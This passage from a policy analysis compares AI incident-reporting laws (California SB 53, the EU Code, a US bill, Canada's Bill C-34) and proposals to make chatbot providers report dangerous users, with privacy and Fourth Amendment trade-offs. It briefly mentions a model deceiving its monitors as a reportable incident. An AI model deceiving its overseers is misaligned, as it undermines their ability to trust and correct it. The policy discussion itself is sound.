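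*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reported in mid-September that a bill of this kind had been introduced but that the United States still had no general system for reporting dangerous AI behavior. A separate draft from June, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would turn the three states' approach into federal law, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. California and Illinois have prepared for a federal system and would each let developers meet the state's reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has designated as at least roughly equivalent. Illinois would also require equivalent audits.

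### Three cases

Suppose someone spends a week asking a chatbot how to make and release a nerve agent. The model refuses every request, the provider bans the account, and nobody is hurt. California and Illinois require no report, because none of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in their laws has occurred. Their 24-hour rule for imminent danger covers only those incidents, so it doesn't apply either. New York's similar law should lead to the same result. The EU requires no report because its duty covers serious incidents, and this case caused no harm.

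Moran's bill would not normally require a report either, because the provider's safeguards worked. If the model had given useful instructions and the user had failed only because he could not obtain the ingredients, the provider would have to report the near miss within seven days and include him as a suspected threat actor. He is equally dangerous in both cases, but the bill would normally require a report about him only if the model failed. That is reasonable for a law about defective models, but it makes the bill a poor way to find dangerous people.

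The state laws do not always require developers to report a user, even after people die. SB 53 would not have required a report on the Tumbler Ridge shooting if it had happened in California, even if the chatbot had helped plan it. Eight deaths are far below the law's threshold, and guns are not among the weapons it lists. The EU Code gives developers ten days to report a death, so they could have to report a similar killing in the EU if the model contributed to it.

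A hacking campaign run with a model, like the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, would probably not be reportable in California. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion or include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attack would also have to proceed without meaningful human oversight, so it might not qualify if hackers chose the targets and approved key steps. The EU duty is broader. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and such breaches would plausibly include break-ins that hackers carried out with the developer's model.

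Moran's bill would very likely require a report, because the campaign would show that the model could speed up attacks on important systems. The developer would also have to describe the suspected hackers, so one filing would serve as both an incident report and a misuse report. Anthropic's response took ten days, so a seven-day deadline could expire during such an investigation, but the bill accepts incomplete first reports and requires updates.

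The rules differ most on the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 does not require a report until the theft results in death or bodily injury, and Illinois uses the same wording. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a theft. Moran's bill would allow seven days and would also cover serious attempts that fail.

The section of California's SB 53 that protects employees who report wrongdoing also counts thefts that lead to property damage, but the section on developers' reports does not. A theft might still become public because, as Merken and Scarcella note, publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But that rule protects shareholders, and a dangerous theft could have little effect on a company's finances.

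Waiting for an injury before reporting is especially hard to defend when model weights are stolen, because the developer can no longer monitor or ban whoever uses the stolen copy. An early report of the theft may be the last useful warning the developer can give.

### Is it enough to report on models?

Privacy is the main reason to limit reporting to the behavior of models rather than users. A developer can tell California that a model deceived its monitors without handing over anyone's conversations, and the state's form has no field for a user's name. A duty to report users would give companies a reason to read more private conversations and pass some of them, including harmless ones, to the government.

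Incident reports should also be far fewer than SARs. California requires its emergency office to review every report from a developer, which would be impractical at the SAR volume of 4.8 million filings a year. Developers can also judge their own systems better than a user's intentions. A developer may be able to tell from its server logs whether someone copied the model's weights, but not whether an angry user means what he types.

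A drawback of incident reporting is that many warnings never reach anyone who could act on them. A person can ask one provider after another for help with a weapon, and be banned by several, without appearing in any incident report, as long as every model refuses. Stronger safeguards make this worse, because each refusal removes a possible reason to report.

Reporting totals could close part of this gap without naming anyone. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers report violations of their usage policies, and these reports could contain only totals. If a government learned that attempts to get help with pathogens had doubled, it could fund defenses or ask for better safeguards. But totals would not help the police find a particular attacker, and they would be hard to compare unless every provider counted violations in the same way.

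The privacy advantage also shrinks as incident reports become more detailed. An EU report must explain the chain of events, which may be hard to do without describing what a user did. Moran's bill goes further by including suspected threat actors in reports and letting Commerce share that information with law enforcement. Its limits on how officials may use a report protect the developer, but a user named in the report would have no right to see or correct it.

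## Proposals for a legal duty to report dangerous users

Incident reports miss dangerous people when every model refuses to help them. A duty to report users would cover these people. Proponents disagree about which users providers should report and to whom, and some critics think the law should not compel reports at all.

### What would trigger a report

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, proposes the narrowest trigger. It would limit monitoring to catastrophic misuse, such as building biological weapons or hacking critical infrastructure. Automated systems would scan only for signs of such misuse that the law had defined in advance, and providers could not send conversations to the government in bulk. Providers would delete the data they collected after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. Police could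 not use the data to pursue lesser crimes they came across, and users could sue over improper access.

These limits would protect most users' privacy, but the scheme would miss most murders. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used guns, so the scheme would not have covered her conversations.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) proposes a duty to report any credible threat of serious, imminent harm. Van Dort cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as a precedent. Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store content for their users. If a service becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime has not happened yet. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, since the provider's own model writes half of each conversation.

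Van Dort's threshold for reporting is close to the standard OpenAI was already using in June 2025, when it decided that the shooter's conversations showed no credible and imminent threat. Under her law, OpenAI could have made the same decision, but it would have risked a fine if it was wrong. She accepts that the law might not resolve such cases. Article 18 requires only a suspicion and does not mention imminence, so a similar rule would have been more likely to cover the shooter's account.

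### How many reports would be wrong

A looser trigger catches more dangerous people and many more harmless ones. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 99% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers then read every flagged case and uphold the flag for 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
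|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After one human review | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| After a second, independent review | 802 | about 100 | 89% |

At ten minutes per case, the first review would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 full-time staff for a year. A company with a billion users could afford that. The 10,000 harmless people who remain are a harder problem, because a report about any of them could send police to their home.

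The second review solves this problem only if the two reviews make unrelated mistakes, as the example assumes. In practice both reviewers would read the same conversation, and a murder scene realistic enough to fool one would often fool the other. To do much better, the second reviewer would need new information that providers rarely have, such as that the user had just bought a gun or threatened a neighbor.

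### Who would receive the reports

Reporting straight to the police is the fastest option, and it is what Article 18 requires. Van Dort proposes that providers report instead to a tipline modeled on the one for child sexual abuse material. The new tipline would consult outside experts on what to pass on to police. She argues that this would relieve companies of decisions they are poorly placed to make. It would also reduce the risk that officers startle a harmless person and the encounter turns violent.

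However, Van Dort would have providers report whatever their algorithms flag as a serious threat. In the example above, one company would send the tipline a million reports, or about 11,000 if its staff reviewed the flags first.

Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, opposes any legal duty to report. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions. Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that AI companies are in a different position because they would have to predict violence from language alone. Health professionals find such predictions difficult even when they know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons.

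Diab points out that police already knew the Tumbler Ridge shooter from mental-health calls and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. OpenAI knew only what she had typed. Diab expects that companies facing a legal duty would report anything ambiguous, leaving an overstretched police force to sort through the reports. People who use chatbots to work through difficult emotions might also stop doing so.

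Diab makes a good case that a provider should not make the final decision about who is dangerous. But that is also a reason to pass the conversation to someone who knows more, and in this case the police knew more. His point about volume is harder to answer, because police cannot check the background of every user an overcautious company reports.

Some commentators in Canada have suggested placing an expert body between AI companies and the police. They cite the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), which receives reports from banks and decides which information to pass to law enforcement. In the United States, by contrast, investigators at hundreds of agencies can search bank reports directly. A body like FINTRAC would keep most false alarms away from the police, though companies would still need a way to report urgent threats directly to the police.

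Diab agrees that such a body could reduce over-reporting and make decisions more accountable. But it would still work from fragments of conversation and depend on companies scanning everyone's chats. A legislature could address the first problem by letting the body check police or medical records. That would make its decisions more accurate, but officials might then look through the medical histories of thousands of harmless people because of something those people typed.

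Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each provider, drawing on police and mental-health expertise. Canada obtained promises of this kind from OpenAI after the shooting. This approach is quick and flexible, but providers can refuse to sign, and the public cannot easily check whether those that sign keep their promises.

### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. Despite pressure after Tumbler Ridge, the bill would not require AI companies to contact the police. The text published by the Parliament of Canada deals with dangerous users in other ways:

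- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately break off and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available.
- The provider must publish a safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for notifying police, the number of notifications it made and the agencies it notified. It must tell the regulator about the circumstances of each notification but may not publish them.
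- A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when providers should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and on what to send and how. It must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner first.

The guidelines would apply when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk, but providers would not have to follow the guidelines. The bill states that it does not require companies to search for harmful content. It exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots.

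A provider would have to disclose any policy it has on contacting the police, but one with no policy could apparently comply by saying so. Disclosure would be a real change for OpenAI, which has not published the criteria its investigators use. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the regulator could fine companies that violate the act up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

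Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has been one of the main critics of compulsory reporting. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (March 2026), he argued that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analyzing private conversations. He sees little difference between typing something into a chatbot and putting it in an email, text message or search query, and thinks all of them deserve the same protection. One difference is that the big AI companies already scan conversations for their own purposes. A reporting duty would still change what happens to the results of those scans, and might encourage companies to scan more.

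Geist supports the bill's disclosure rules. When the government introduced the bill, however, he objected in *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) to how much it leaves undecided. For example, its definition of a chatbot service covers any system "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet that test, but later regulations could exempt systems that serve only certain purposes. In testimony to a parliamentary committee on December 1, reproduced in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026), he counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that does not exist yet.

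Some critics think that even disclosure goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will feel encouraged by the rule to give police private chats that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This is plausible, because a company that had to publish a figure of zero might look careless after the next attack. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also has privacy concerns about compulsory reporting, and adds that reporting is a last resort that takes effect only once harm is imminent. The Centre puts more weight on how companies design their systems. The bill's rule on crisis services partly follows that approach, since it applies as soon as a user expresses an intention to hurt someone.

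As of December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The government has a majority and can decide which amendments pass. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that an opposition member told the House that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules and guidance. The guidelines on notifying police are therefore unlikely before 2028.

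The bill also requires a review within three years of the bill taking effect, and the review must recommend whether to make notification compulsory. Parliament may not receive that recommendation before 2030.

### Why US law favors reporting without searching

A US law requiring AI companies to monitor their users would face a serious challenge under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. Two Supreme Court rulings make it easier to defend requiring banks to monitor their customers. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act. De Mello Barreto notes that the act covered specific categories of transactions and did not give the government direct access to bank records without legal process. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the court held that customers generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they share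 with a bank.

Congress could probably require providers to monitor chatbot conversations if courts treated them like bank records, but rulings since 2010 make that treatment doubtful. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails stored by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended Fourth Amendment protection to records of where a person's cell phone has been, even though the phone company holds them.

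Courts applying *Carpenter* consider how revealing the information is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether its collection is automatic and hard to avoid. Chats can reveal more than location records because people type their thoughts into them. The argument for protecting chats is weakest on the last factor, because users choose what to type, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. De Mello Barreto expects this difference to matter less as AI becomes part of ordinary software. *Carpenter* might not rule out all record-keeping, but it makes a duty to monitor every conversation hard to defend.

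A duty only to report is much safer constitutionally than a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a company that searches its own service for its own reasons. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the law on reporting child sexual abuse material because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". That law leaves providers free not to search. If Congress required them to search, a defendant could argue that the provider had acted as an agent of the government and needed a warrant. A court that agreed might exclude the evidence, which could make some dangerous users harder to convict.

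Experts at a new tipline might need a warrant to read more of a user's history than the provider had already reviewed, except in an emergency. That risk comes from *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), in which a federal appeals court held that the national clearinghouse for child abuse reports was a government entity or agent. Its analyst had opened an email and attachments that the provider's staff had not viewed, and the court treated this as a search.

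But a duty to report only what a company finds can also discourage it from looking. Suppose two providers have equally dangerous users. One reads flagged conversations and finds 500 cases to report. It pays for the reviewers, risks a penalty for each case it handles badly, and may lose customers who dislike the monitoring. The other never looks, so it has nothing to report. De Mello Barreto warns that providers might also choose designs that prevent them from looking, such as running models on users' devices or processing data while it is encrypted. Meta already cannot read most WhatsApp messages because they are encrypted by default.

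This danger may be limited for large companies, since the big AI providers already search for child sexual abuse material voluntarily. But hash matching makes much of that search cheap and accurate. Looking for people who intend violence costs more and produces more mistakes, so a small company under financial pressure would have good reason to avoid it.

De Mello Barreto also considers a duty to keep records, which investigators could obtain through legal process. Nobody at the company would have to read them. The records would help police reconstruct an attack or investigate someone they already suspected, but would rarely alert them to new suspects.

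### Liability for staying silent

Courts could also create pressure to report without a new statute by letting victims sue a provider that knew about a threat and did nothing. The usual analogy is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, and the student killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

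A provider whose staff have read a user's plan to kill a named person is in a similar position to a therapist who hears such a plan from a patient. The provider may also have a written record of the threat, which a therapist often lacks. If companies were liable for what they should have known, they would no longer benefit from not reviewing users' conversations.

The analogy has weaknesses. A therapist has professional training, knows the patient and can ask further questions, while a provider may have only a few messages from someone whose real name it does not know. Many threats also have no identifiable victim to warn. California later narrowed the therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable person, and a similar limit would exclude most plans for a mass shooting.

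Compulsory warnings may also do harm. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states as they adopted different rules for therapists and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients stop confiding in therapists or therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate comes from a single study of state-level data, and people may not treat chatbots as they treat therapists. Still, the finding supports Diab's concern that people will stop talking if they expect a report.

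A provider could also face a lawsuit whatever it did if victims could sue over a failure to report and users could sue over a mistaken report. A safe harbor for good-faith reports would solve that problem, but it would encourage defensive filing, because reporting would be the safe choice in every doubtful case. If courts punished companies for failing to look for misuse, criminal defendants could argue that the government had in effect compelled the search, which the court in *Rosenow* found had not happened there.

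### Users who move to another service

A report is of little use if the provider does not know who the user is. Banks verify their customers' identities, but someone may be able to open a chatbot account with little more than an email address. Know-your-customer rules could address this problem. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed them for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train advanced models. These companies would verify large customers, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Feldman and colleagues (2026) proposed know-your-customer checks for biological AI tools.

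Both proposals would affect relatively few customers, many of them companies or laboratories that are used to paperwork. Verifying the identity of every chatbot user would be much more intrusive. Geist's testimony on the age checks in Bill C-34 describes the likely problems: identity documents can leak, people without them lose access, and the firms doing the checks are often foreign. A compromise would be to verify only users who want access to the riskiest capabilities, such as detailed help with pathogens. That would not identify a user who talks about shooting people, since that requires no special access.

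Verified identity would also make it harder for banned users to return under a new name, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, but it would not stop them from switching to a competitor. De Mello Barreto sees this as a main reason for central reporting, because an authority that received reports from every provider could recognize when several concerned the same person and alert other developers.

Providers could also warn each other directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. Sharing technical signs of an attack is fairly uncontroversial, but sharing the names of banned customers carries antitrust risk. US law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to refuse someone service can look like an illegal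 boycott.

US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law, but their statement mainly covered technical data. Banks have more certainty, because section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act expressly lets them discuss suspicious customers with each other. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill on information sharing between AI companies in July 2026.

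Clear permission to share would encourage companies to warn each other, but it would also spread their mistakes. If other providers had copied the bans that Anthropic later reversed on appeal, those users might have lost access to every major model and had to appeal to each company separately. Providers could reduce this risk by sharing only cases that a person has reviewed and by telling each other when they reverse a ban.

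None of these measures would reach someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Know-your-customer rules for computing providers would not help much, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so such a user could stay well below any threshold aimed at developers. Stricter reporting rules might push careful criminals toward open models, leaving providers to report mainly people who are impulsive, careless or joking.
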